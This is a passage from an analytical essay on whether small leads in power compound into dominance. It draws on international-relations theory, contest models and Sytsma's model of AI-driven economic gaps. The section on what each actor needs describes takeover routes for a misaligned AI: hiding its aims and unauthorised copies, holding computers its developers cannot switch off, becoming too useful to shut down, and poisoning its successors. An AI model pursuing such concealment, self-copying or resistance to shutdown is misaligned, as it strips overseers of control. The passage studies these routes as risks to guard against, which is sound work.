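If A passes, B will press the button, because a 60 per cent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 60 per cent of 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins because A would rather lose than risk a shared disaster, not because B has a better strategy or more resources. People facing a system indifferent to their survival could be in A's position.

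### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could gain control without any system planning to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and workers spend them on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

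If AI replaces human labour, this dependence weakens. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to delegate a little more to AI is reasonable for whoever makes it. People who expect AI to take over a profession also have less reason to train for it, which makes replacement more likely.

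A loss of human influence in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying against restrictions. A government could tax them and pay citizens an income, but then citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their work. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish a relative loss, in which people may become richer while their influence shrinks, from an absolute loss, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. The relative loss would be harder to notice because the economy would be growing.

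In the other versions of the argument, rivals can identify a power that is pulling ahead and unite against it. In this version there may be no such power, because millions of separate decisions move influence away from people. The paper describes mechanisms but does not estimate their strength.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. People respond to what they expect, as depositors do when they withdraw their money from a bank they think will fail, so workers and voters who expected AI to displace them might organise against it long before it did. Kulveit et al. consider this possibility and argue that the same economic pressures would also influence the politics and culture people rely on to resist. Neither side offers a way to measure which effect would be larger.

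### What each kind of actor needs

A misaligned system, a small group of people using AI and a leading state would each need to hold, hide and reinvest different things.

| Actor | What it must hold | What it must hide | What it must reinvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI system | Computers that its developers can't or won't switch off | Its aims and any unauthorised copies | Money, access and computing power, to run more copies |
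| Small group using AI | Privileged access to a leading system, and authority over institutions | Its plan, and perhaps how capable the system is | Influence, to put obedient AI systems in more posts |
| Leading state | More than half of world output, alone or with allies | The technology behind its growth | Output, to make chips, robots and AI labour |

The misaligned system begins with the weakest position, because its developers own the computers it runs on. It could improve that position by copying itself elsewhere, or by becoming so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. Chan and colleagues also warn that it could "poison" the development of its successors. Those successors would then share its aims, and it could gain power through them without owning anything.

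A small group already has legal and physical access to the computers, but soldiers, officials and employees may refuse to help it. Chan and his co-authors expect that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose help such a group needs. In Forethought's analysis, a group that seized power in the leading country could also use obedient AI to block the trade that spreads technology. A coup could thus turn a national lead into a global one.

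A leading state has to keep its technology secret for long enough, though it can't hide its growth and doesn't need to. Secrecy is difficult if thousands of its companies want to sell the technology.

### Rivals that intervene before the leader pulls away

A rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act early. Chan and his co-authors think the prospect of a decisive military lead could push rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Davidson sets military intervention aside, so his conclusion covers only the economics. In the example where the leader grows at 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world at 3 per cent, the rest of the world produces more than the leader for the first 4.7 years. Throughout that period it would have the resources to stop the leader, if it recognised the danger and could agree on what to do.

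Faster progress would leave people less time to respond to an AI's gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the technological and political changes of the past century happening in a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but people and institutions would still need time to deliberate.

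Diffusion could prevent the gap from opening. If the leader's technology spreads and the rest of the world grows by 20 per cent a year instead of 3, while the leader still grows by 30, the leader needs almost 14 years to reach half of world output instead of 4.7. Chan and his co-authors suggest that diffusion could help to preserve checks on power, and that advances in areas that favour defence could make relations between rivals more stable. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for this by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

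## Why opposition, overextension and friction may make gains level off

No state has ever ruled the whole world, and no company has ever owned the whole economy. In most explanations, growth makes further growth harder because rivals resist, distant territory is difficult to hold, and large organisations are hard to direct. An actor that makes only small gains may avoid some of these obstacles.

### Opposition from rivals

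The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that "in international politics, success leads to failure." Waltz founded neorealism, which explains states' behaviour mainly by the distribution of power among them and the absence of any authority above them. Unlike the older realist Hans Morgenthau, who assumed that a rational statesman always wants more power, Waltz treats power as a means and thinks a state can have too much of it as well as too little. A weak state may tempt others to attack it, and a very strong one may cause them to arm and unite.

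No world government protects states from one another, so each has to provide for its own safety. If one becomes much stronger than the rest, it could attack them or dictate terms, and they can't be sure that it won't. So they build up their forces or ally with one another, which makes further gains harder for the strong state.

A balance can form even if no state wants one. In his earlier book *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compared states to firms in a market. Every firm would like a high price, but each undercuts the others to win customers, and the price falls. Similarly, every state might like to dominate, but each tries to stop the others. The argument assumes only that states want to survive and have no authority above them. States that respond badly to a threat lose territory or independence, and others copy whatever worked.

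Waltz contrasted this with a contest to lead a political party. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the others hurry to support that candidate, because the winner can offer them jobs and won't destroy them. A state that helps another to dominate has no such assurance, so Waltz expected states to join the weaker side when they are free to choose. The usual evidence comes from Europe, where coalitions eventually defeated Habsburg, French and German attempts to dominate the continent, as McCallion (2024) recounts in *Grand strategy*.

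Rivals must notice a series of small gains before they can stop it. Suppose they react only when a state grows by more than 3 per cent in a year, and it grows by 2 per cent. After twenty years it is 49 per cent stronger and no rival has reacted. If they instead reacted once its strength was more than 10 per cent above the original level, they would do so in the fifth year. Waltz (2000) observed that relative strength is harder to judge when there are several great powers, because uncertainties multiply and it is hard to tell how strong or united a coalition will be.

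Rivals may also notice a gain without feeling threatened by it. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) describes Stephen Walt's revision of Waltz's theory. Walt argues that states respond to threats more than to power alone. In his account, the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. A distant state that grows through trade might therefore meet less resistance than a weaker neighbour that has just moved a border fence.

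Even rivals that feel threatened may each leave resistance to the others. Suppose a state seizes something, and each of five neighbours loses 2 units as a result. Reversing the seizure would take 6 units. Together the neighbours lose 10, so they would benefit from acting. But any one of them acting alone would spend 6 to save 2, so none acts unless they can agree to share the burden.

They must also have the resources to do it. A rival doesn't always have to match the leader's strength, since nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike can deter conquest by a much richer country. But the rival can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a border fence, so it needs other ways to resist small gains. Waltz's theory also doesn't predict how quickly a balance will form, and one that forms after the leader has outgrown everyone else combined would come too late.

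### The rising cost of expansion

A state may stop expanding even if its rivals do nothing. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, argues that a state expands until the next gain costs at least as much as it brings in. At first, new territory and trade bring in revenue that pays for more soldiers, and each further gain costs less. Beyond some size, the cost of each gain begins to rise. Gilpin therefore draws the cost of expansion as a U-shaped curve, and the growth of a state's power as the S-shaped curve described in the first section.

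In the following invented example, each province brings in 10 units a year.

| Provinces held | Yearly cost of the latest province | Total yearly surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | 9 | 16 |
| 7 | 12 | 14 |

The gains appear to compound over the first three conquests, but the state stops at six provinces because a seventh would cost 12 and bring in only 10.

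Gilpin gives several reasons why the costs of expansion rise. Deserts, forests and seas make some land expensive to conquer. When a system of states is young, the open space between the states lets one such as Rome or Carthage grow for decades in relative isolation. As the space fills up, the expanding states collide. Local people may also resist harder than the conqueror is willing to fight. McCallion gives the example of Afghanistan, where Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States each found that control cost more than it was worth.

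Large states are also expensive to hold together. Gilpin cites the historian Mark Elvin, who suggested that an empire's costs grow geometrically with its size while its resources grow only arithmetically, because it needs more troops on its borders and more officials to run it. A region that becomes rich may also decide to break away and keep its own taxes. Augustus helped prevent this by offering Roman citizenship to colonial elites, and Chinese emperors did so by keeping their cities as centres of administration, so that none became a commercial rival to the capital.

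A state that stops expanding still has to pay for what it holds, and Gilpin expects this cost to rise faster than the state's ability to pay. If each of the six provinces in the table cost 3 units more, a yearly surplus of 16 would become a deficit of 2. The state could then break even by giving up one province.

He attributes part of the increase to other countries. Rivals copy the leader's weapons and industrial methods, and can adopt the latest proven version without paying to develop it. Allies contribute less than their share to the common defence, because they know the leader will pay for it in its own interest. At home, people come to expect higher private consumption and more public spending, which leaves less for investment and slows growth.

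In the middle of the seventeenth century, the Dutch Republic led Europe in finance and industry. As its enemies multiplied, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. Food prices rose, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive, until Britain overtook the Republic. The Dutch lost the surplus that had paid for their position, though they did not become poorer in absolute terms.

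Gilpin offers this as a plausible reading of history and says he has not tested it scientifically. Some of the history in his book suggests that gains can level off very late. He writes that before the modern era, one state in every known civilisation eventually brought its whole system under imperial rule. Such an empire stopped growing only after defeating its main rivals. The Byzantine and Chinese empires then lasted about a thousand years each, including centuries of decline. In 1981 Gilpin thought American dominance was under severe strain, but ten years later the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States had no comparable rival.

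His account of decline at home also depends on citizens demanding a share of the surplus. He notes that Soviet governments could hold down consumption to pay for defence. A government that relied on AI for its workers and soldiers might find it even easier to do this.

### Distance and overreach

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote that a state is strongest at home and grows weaker as it operates farther away. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient and summed it up as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering's *Proximity, maps and conflict*, 2012).

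Suppose state A has a strength of 100 at its capital and state B has 80. The capitals are 1,000 kilometres apart, and each state loses 4 units of strength for every 100 kilometres from its capital. A is stronger up to 750 kilometres from its capital, and B is stronger beyond that. If A grows to 110, the dividing line moves to 875 kilometres. At 120, A is as strong as B even in B's capital, and if A grows any further, B survives only because A allows it to.

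In this example, the gradient protects B from any lead smaller than 40 units, but it does not make A's gains shrink, because each extra 10 units of strength moves the line by the same 125 kilometres. Returns would diminish only if the example included something else, such as mountains that make each kilometre harder to gain than the last, or a border that lengthens as A expands.

A can also change the gradient by acquiring bases along the way. If these halved A's loss of strength, A would match B in B's capital without growing. A series of ports and airfields, none of them worth fighting a war over, could therefore make each later gain easier.

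Pickering tested ten measures of the distance between states on data from 1946 to 2001. The data covered 553,274 pairs of states in particular years, of which 294 were at war. He argues that distance remains an important predictor of war, whichever measure researchers use. This is consistent with Boulding's idea, but neighbours also have more to quarrel about. In 1962 Boulding thought strength was hard but possible to measure. By 1989 he thought measuring it was "virtually impossible". *Power, Parity, and Place*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that scholars who leave out the gradient misjudge the relative power of states.

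Distance has much less effect on some kinds of power. An intruder can break into a computer on another continent almost as easily as one in the next street, and the American sanctions described earlier reach companies with no presence in the United States. Distance would probably be a minor obstacle for an AI system that gathers passwords and computing power.

In *On War*, published in 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that an attacking force usually weakens as it advances. It loses soldiers to battle and illness, and leaves others behind to guard its supply lines and the places it has captured. The defender also weakens as it loses territory and supplies, so the attacker can gain an advantage for a while. Eventually the attacker reaches what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where it has just enough strength left to defend what it has taken. If it goes further,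 it risks a counter-attack that is usually more forceful than the original attack.

Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, in which Clausewitz served on the Russian side, is the standard example. A chart by the French engineer Charles Joseph Minard shows 422,000 men crossing the border, 100,000 reaching Moscow and 10,000 returning.

In the invented example of the provinces, a state that takes one too many loses 2 units a year, whereas Clausewitz's attacker can lose everything. An army in the middle of a campaign can't easily stop to recover, while a state that takes one small piece of territory at a time can fortify each piece before taking the next. The danger of going past the culminating point is therefore greatest in fast conquests, and patience is one way to avoid it. The attacker still has to recognise that point, which Clausewitz thought took fine judgement because an advancing army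 tends to be carried along by its own success.

### Control loss in a large organisation

In the 1967 article *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that a firm can't keep growing indefinitely because a larger firm needs more layers of managers, and some of what the people at the top want gets lost at each layer. Managers summarise information as they pass it up, interpret instructions as they pass them down, and have aims of their own. Williamson compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which a drawing of an owl became a cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version.

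The losses compound with each layer. If each layer carries out 90 per cent of what it is told, two layers deliver 81 per cent and six deliver about 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

To see how this limits growth, suppose that each manager directs five people and that only the bottom layer makes anything. Each new layer multiplies the number of workers by 5 but their useful output by only 4.5. Suppose also that each worker costs 1 unit, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce goods worth 1.6 by doing exactly what those at the top want. A firm with three layers below the top has 125 workers and makes a profit of about 21. With four layers it has 625 workers and makes about 31. With five it has 3,125 workers, each of whom produces goods worth only 0.94, and it loses about 173.

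This result depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure. If each layer carried out 99 per cent of its instructions, the firm would still be profitable with thirteen layers and 1.2 billion workers, so control loss would set no practical limit. Williamson later argued that a company could reduce the loss by dividing itself into semi-independent businesses, with a head office that judges them by their profits. In 1978 the economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on how supervisors check the work.

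An AI system made up of many near-identical copies might lose less control than a human organisation. If the copies shared the same aims, none would distort a report to win a promotion. One copy could also pass its complete records to another, whereas a human manager would write a summary.

Some of the loss would remain. A copy that directs a million others can't read everything they produce, so it also needs summaries. Its instructions would leave gaps, which copies that had worked on different tasks might fill differently. Identical copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, and might not catch one another's. Nobody has measured how large these losses would be in an organisation of that size, and the difference between 90 and 99 per cent per layer is enough to change the outcome.

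### Feedback that counters or amplifies a change

In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two ways a system can respond to a change. Negative feedback counters the change, as when rivals arm against a state that has conquered a neighbour. Positive feedback amplifies it, as when the conquest frightens other neighbours into submission and gives the state more resources for the next war.

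Officials have often feared positive feedback, in which a small local loss can grow as its effects spread. Schweller quotes Dean Acheson, who warned the American cabinet in 1947 that if Greece came under Russian control, Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe would be affected. If negative feedback usually prevails instead, the states near Greece would resist more strongly, and the United States could safely ignore most distant losses.

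Jervis found both negative and positive feedback in international politics. Broadly, he expected negative feedback when other states see a gain as a danger to themselves and are still strong enough to resist it. He expected positive feedback when a victory brings resources the winner can use again, or persuades others that resistance is hopeless. Schweller adds that some states side with a rising power because they hope to share in its gains, even if it doesn't threaten them.

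Positive and negative feedback can operate at once, and the negative feedback isn't always strong enough to make gains level off. Suppose a state with a strength of 100 faces a coalition with 120. Each conquest adds 6 to the state's strength and leads the coalition to add 4. After ten conquests both have 160, and after the eleventh the state is ahead. To stay ahead, the coalition would have to match each gain in full.

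Leaders' beliefs about feedback can also change which kind they get. Jervis pointed out that leaders who expect one defeat to lead to another may hurry to defend the next country, and so prevent the defeats they feared. A state that has just backed down may be firmer in the next dispute because it worries that others now think it weak. But if every state trusts that a balance will form without its help, each may leave the task to the others, and a power that makes small gains can keep making them.

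## Models in which the outcome turns on a threshold

Two models show how a threshold could determine whether a small advantage grows into dominance or fades away. One, from economists who study conflict, describes rivals who repeatedly fight over the same resources. The other, Sytsma's RAND model, describes two economies that both grow by using AI.

### Decisiveness in a repeated contest

Economists most often use a contest function that Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying. If side 1 commits F1 units of resources and side 2 commits F2, side 1's share of the prize is

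p = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

and side 2 gets the rest. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. If one side commits twice as much as the other, it gets twice as large a share when m = 1, about 1.4 times as large when m = 0.5, and four times as large when m = 2.

Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) pointed out that the same approach could describe wars, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. When m is extremely high, the side with the larger force takes everything, as in Frederick Lanchester's equations for battles. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, calls a contest with a low m "noisy" because effort has less influence on who wins. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery.

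Suppose two sides start with 55 and 45 units. In each round they commit all their units, and the formula divides the 100 units between them for the next round. The table gives the leader's share.

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 55% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 55% | 99.8% |

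Each round multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides by m. The lead therefore shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1, whatever its size. When m is just above 1, the lead grows slowly. With m = 1.1, a side that starts with 55 per cent has 58 per cent after five rounds and 79 per cent after twenty.

An actor that makes small gains would not stake all its resources in a single round. If each side stakes a tenth of its resources in each round and m = 2, the leader holds 58 per cent of the combined resources after five rounds, 62 per cent after ten and 76 per cent after twenty. The lead still compounds, but more slowly, so the rival has much longer to notice it.

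In Hirshleifer's account, p can also be the chance of winning the whole prize. With m = 2, the leader would then have a 60 per cent chance of taking all 100 units in the first round and a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The version in which the two sides share the prize is closer to a gradual accumulation of small gains.

A lead can compound from round to round even though extra effort within each round brings diminishing returns. Suppose m = 2 and the rival commits 100 units. If the leader raises its own commitment from 100 to 120, its share rises from 50 to 59 per cent. The next 20 units raise it to 66 per cent, and the 20 after that to 72 per cent. Someone who looked only at the gain from each extra unit could conclude that the advantage was levelling off.

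Estimating m from real contests is difficult. Jia and his co-authors discuss several problems, including endogeneity, which arises because the sides choose their effort partly based on how they expect the contest to go. If a weak side commits little because it expects to lose, its defeat is weaker evidence of how well effort works.

### When the weaker side fights harder

The table assumes that both sides commit the same fraction of their resources. In Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the poorer side often gains ground because it has reason to commit a larger fraction to fighting. The richer side gains only when the conflict is decisive enough.

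For example, suppose two sides have 60 and 40 units, and each divides its units between producing and fighting. Their output goes into a common pot, which the contest function divides according to how much each side put into fighting. If m = 1 and each side chooses the effort that maximizes its income, given the other's choice, each puts 25 units into fighting, which is 42 per cent of the richer side's resources and 62.5 per cent of the poorer side's. Together they produce 50 units and get 25 each, so the side that began with 60 per cent of the resources ends with half the income.

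Both sides stop at the same effort because they face the same trade-off. Moving one unit from production to fighting shrinks the pot by one unit, whichever side moves it. If both sides chose their effort this way in the 55:45 contest with m = 2, each would put about 33 units into fighting and they would share the pot equally. The leader's rise to 99.8 per cent depends on the weaker side not putting a larger share of its resources into fighting than the leader does.

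The weaker side can do this only while it has resources to spare. Suppose the two sides have 90 and 10 units. The weaker side commits all 10, and the stronger side chooses its best response.

| Decisiveness | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's share of the pot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1 | 22 | 32% |
| m = 3 | 21 | 10% |
| m = 4 | 19 | 7% |

The poorer side more than triples its share when m = 1, keeps its original share when m = 3, and ends with a smaller share when m = 4. The threshold still exists, but it is well above 1.

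Extra effort by the weaker side can also create a threshold in the size of the lead. In the repeated contest over all the resources, with m = 2, the threshold is four to one if the weaker side always commits twice as large a fraction of its resources as the leader does. A three-to-one lead falls to 2.25 to one in the next round and eventually disappears, while a five-to-one lead rises to 6.25 to one in the next round.

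Hirshleifer suggests that the paradox helps explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. It may be less useful for explaining rivalry between states. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models people who fight over resources within their group but cooperate against other groups. Within a group, less productive people have an advantage because they give up less income when they spend time and money on weapons. Between groups, the more productive side has the advantage because it can mobilise resources more easily.

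### The conditions for rivals to coexist

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when rivals can keep coexisting under anarchy, a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He considered anarchy a fragile kind of order. His examples include states competing for the world's resources, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, and male elephant seals.

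Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. Returns to fighting must diminish strongly, meaning that decisiveness is low enough, and each participant's income must stay above the minimum needed to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy can give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state he called "amorphy".

The two conditions affect each other, because rivals put more into fighting when fighting is more decisive. In the common-pot example, suppose each side has 50 units. With m = 0.5, each puts about 17 into fighting and ends with an income of 33. With m = 1, each ends with 25, and with m = 2, each ends with only 17. If each needs 20 to survive, two equally matched rivals can coexist in the first two cases but not in the third.

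Hirshleifer's conditions are for the system's survival and do not guarantee equality. Below the threshold, a side that always fights harder can still gain a large and permanent lead. Suppose one side always commits twice as large a fraction of its resources as the other in a repeated contest. If m = 0.5, its share of the total resources levels off at two-thirds. If m = 0.9, its share levels off at about 99.8 per cent, leaving the rival with almost nothing.

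### Contests that allow peace or surrender

Tullock's formula has an odd implication. If one side commits nothing and the other commits a single unit, the second side takes everything. Two unarmed rivals therefore can't remain at peace, because either could raise its share from half to the whole prize at almost no cost. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in 1989, in which the result depends on the difference between the two commitments instead of their ratio:

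p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F2 − F1)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k measures how strongly the difference affects the result. A side that commits nothing still gets something. Hirshleifer thought this was more realistic when there are places to hide, information is poor, or the winner is tired or distracted. Even a victor that meets no resistance has to use resources to find and carry off the spoils.

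Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side and k = 0.04. If neither side arms, each gets 50. Committing one unit would raise a side's share by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither side gains by doing it. Now suppose the prize is worth 400 to the first side and 100 to the second. The first side commits about 66 units and the second commits nothing. The second side still gets about 7 per cent of the prize, worth 6.7 to it. Matching the first side's effort would cost it 66 and bring in only 50.

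Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, worked out every equilibrium of this contest and sorted them into peace, submission, insurgency and war. In this analysis, better weapons are an important cause of conflict and less often end it.

If the sides repeat this contest, the threshold depends on their combined resources. With k = 0.01, a side that starts with 55 units against 45 falls from 55 to 52.5 per cent of the total after one round. If both sides had five times as much, 275 against 225, the leader would rise from 55 to 62 per cent. Two rivals that grow at the same rate could therefore pass from a stable rivalry to an unstable one without either gaining on the other. With k = 0.01, the change comes when their combined resources reach 200 units.

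The loser also survives in this version. With k = 0.04 and 100 units in total, a leader that starts with 55 units ends up with about 98 per cent, and its rival with about 2 per cent.

### A model of two economies competing with AI

Sytsma models a leading economy and a follower after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do any work a person can. The model tracks three gaps between them: the technology gap, X, in how good their AI is; the deployment gap, Z, in how widely they use it; and the hardware gap, H, in their capacity to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the economies are equal, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 1 means it is about 2.7 times the follower's.

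With dX/dt for the yearly change in X, and the same for Z and H, the equations are:

dX/dt = φ + λx·X + β·min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μ·Y + λh·H

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They last between three months and two years and then fade. The three λ terms represent self-feedback, the effect of a gap on its own growth. A negative λ makes a gap close over time, as when the follower copies the leader's technology. For example, λx = −0.14 would halve the technology gap about every five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI further.

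The other terms connect the gaps. With a larger deployment gap, the leader learns more from using its AI, and β measures how much this improves its technology. Better technology also lets the leader use its AI more widely, to an extent set by ρ. The leader can't run more AI than its hardware allows, so the first equation uses the smaller of Z and H, and τ pulls deployment back towards what the hardware can support.

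Y is the income gap, and μ measures how much of that gap the leader turns into extra hardware. Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital, such as factories. If capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, Y equals X + Z.

### The stability test

After the head start has faded, if hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment determine whether the remaining gaps close. The gaps close if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. If either condition fails, even a very small lead grows.

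Sytsma illustrates the test with several sets of invented values. In the "scaling wall" case, AI stops improving much and others soon catch up. In the "development flywheel" case, others also catch up quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from using its AI.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology self-feedback (λx) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| Deployment self-feedback (λz) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
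| Sum of the two | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Product of the two | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Learning from use (β) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Effect of technology on use (ρ) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cross-feedback (β × ρ) | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Result | Lead fades | Lead grows |

To see why the products matter, suppose the flywheel leader's technology gap stays at 1. It adds 0.9 a year to the deployment gap, which loses 20 per cent a year and so grows until gain and loss are equal, at 4.5. A deployment gap of 4.5 would add about 4 a year to the technology gap, which loses only 0.2. In the scaling-wall case, the deployment gap would reach only 0.4, adding 0.02 a year to a technology gap that loses 0.25.

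With the flywheel values, the gaps soon grow at a continuous rate of about 70 per cent a year. They therefore double about once a year, just as the logarithm of the leader's advantage doubles in each round of the contest with m = 2. Because the gaps are logarithms, the leader's actual advantage grows much faster. If the leader began with a 10 per cent lead in both technology and deployment, its technology would be more than 20 times as good as its rival's after five years, provided it never ran short of hardware. In the scaling-wall case, the lead eventually halves about every four years.

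A shortage of hardware changes the condition for the gaps to close, but the follower may still not catch up. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps now close only if λx + λh + μ is below zero and λx × (λh + μ) is greater than β × μ. In the flywheel case, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the second condition fails (0.02 is less than 0.09) and the lead still grows. The gaps would double about every four and a half years instead of every year. Sytsma calls this a hardware "moat", in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, learns more by using it and earns still more.

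When ordinary capital adjusts slowly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap takes longer to appear, but the test gives the same result. The delay might give the follower some time to catch up, though the technology gap would keep widening in the meantime.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma chose a range for each and ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with either fast or slow capital. In each of the eight settings, 20 to 24 per cent of runs passed the stability test.

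A longer head start made the results more extreme but didn't make instability more common. With fast capital, a 100-fold income gap opened within twenty years in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a 24-month one. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year for twenty years to open a gap that large.

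Many unstable runs did not reach a 100-fold gap, and in those the leader's income after twenty years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. An advantage can therefore grow in Sytsma's sense without bringing the leader close to control within two decades.

The 100-fold gap was reached in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them λx was positive, so the technology lead reinforced itself. In another 80, the leader relied on reinvesting its income in hardware. In only 2 did the leader rely on the flywheel alone, partly because a leader that rapidly expands its use of AI soon runs short of hardware. According to Sytsma, the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

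These numbers don't measure how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the range is positive. Whenever λx is positive, a leader that is ahead on all three measures gets further ahead in technology, because nothing else in the first equation can reduce its lead. The choice of range therefore guaranteed that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would be unstable.

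About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of those with a negative λx. More than half of the runs with a negative λx converged, but none of those with a positive λx did. The overall share of runs that converged therefore depended on which values of λx Sytsma sampled.

In his post about the report, Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", and cites the 40 to 60 per cent of runs that reached a 100-fold gap. But nearly all those runs assume that a technology lead reinforces itself, which is one of the main things in dispute. The report is more cautious and describes the results as structural patterns, not forecasts. The remaining 82 runs support the more modest claim that reinvestment alone can produce a huge lead under some assumptions.

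The highest value of λx is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 logarithmic units a year, equivalent to doubling every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of the improvement would matter for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after others copied its advances. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

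However, that calculation gives the amount by which the gap would grow each year, while λx is proportional to the gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1. Suppose the leader starts with a gap of 0.1, a lead of about 10 per cent. After ten years, its technology would be about 160 times as good as its rival's if the gap grew by 0.5 a year, and nearly 3 million times as good if the gap grew by 50 per cent a year. Both leads would be enormous, but the second depends on much stronger feedback than the calculation supports.

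Sytsma also had no historical evidence for β or ρ, so he sampled both from 0 to 1. He had better evidence for the other kinds of self-feedback, and based the range for deployment on the spread of smartphones and the range for hardware on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He treated every value in a range as equally likely and drew each parameter independently, although some might be related in reality. For instance, a leader that learns a lot from using its AI may also be easier to copy, because more people outside the country can see what the AI does.

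### Whether late intervention works

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after falling far behind. He took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and changed some parameters from then on.

One policy, "full-stack denial", would restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and make new infrastructure harder to build. It slows the leader's technology and weakens the link between income and hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", would use technical standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the twenty years.

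| Policy and strength | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technology reinforced itself, even strong denial delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of only 1.3 years in the runs that still reached it. Without self-reinforcing technology, the average delay was 6.9 years.

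The difference is partly due to how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5. A run that starts at 0.25 is still at 0.19 afterwards, so its technology lead keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3, if a government could achieve that, would have prevented many more of these runs from reaching a 100-fold gap. The figures for runs without self-reinforcing technology also come from only about 80 cases.

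Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is clearest when technology reinforces itself. In that case, strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of runs if the follower begins early, and in far fewer if it waits. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, its strength makes a large difference, and a follower that reacted late but forcefully might still succeed.

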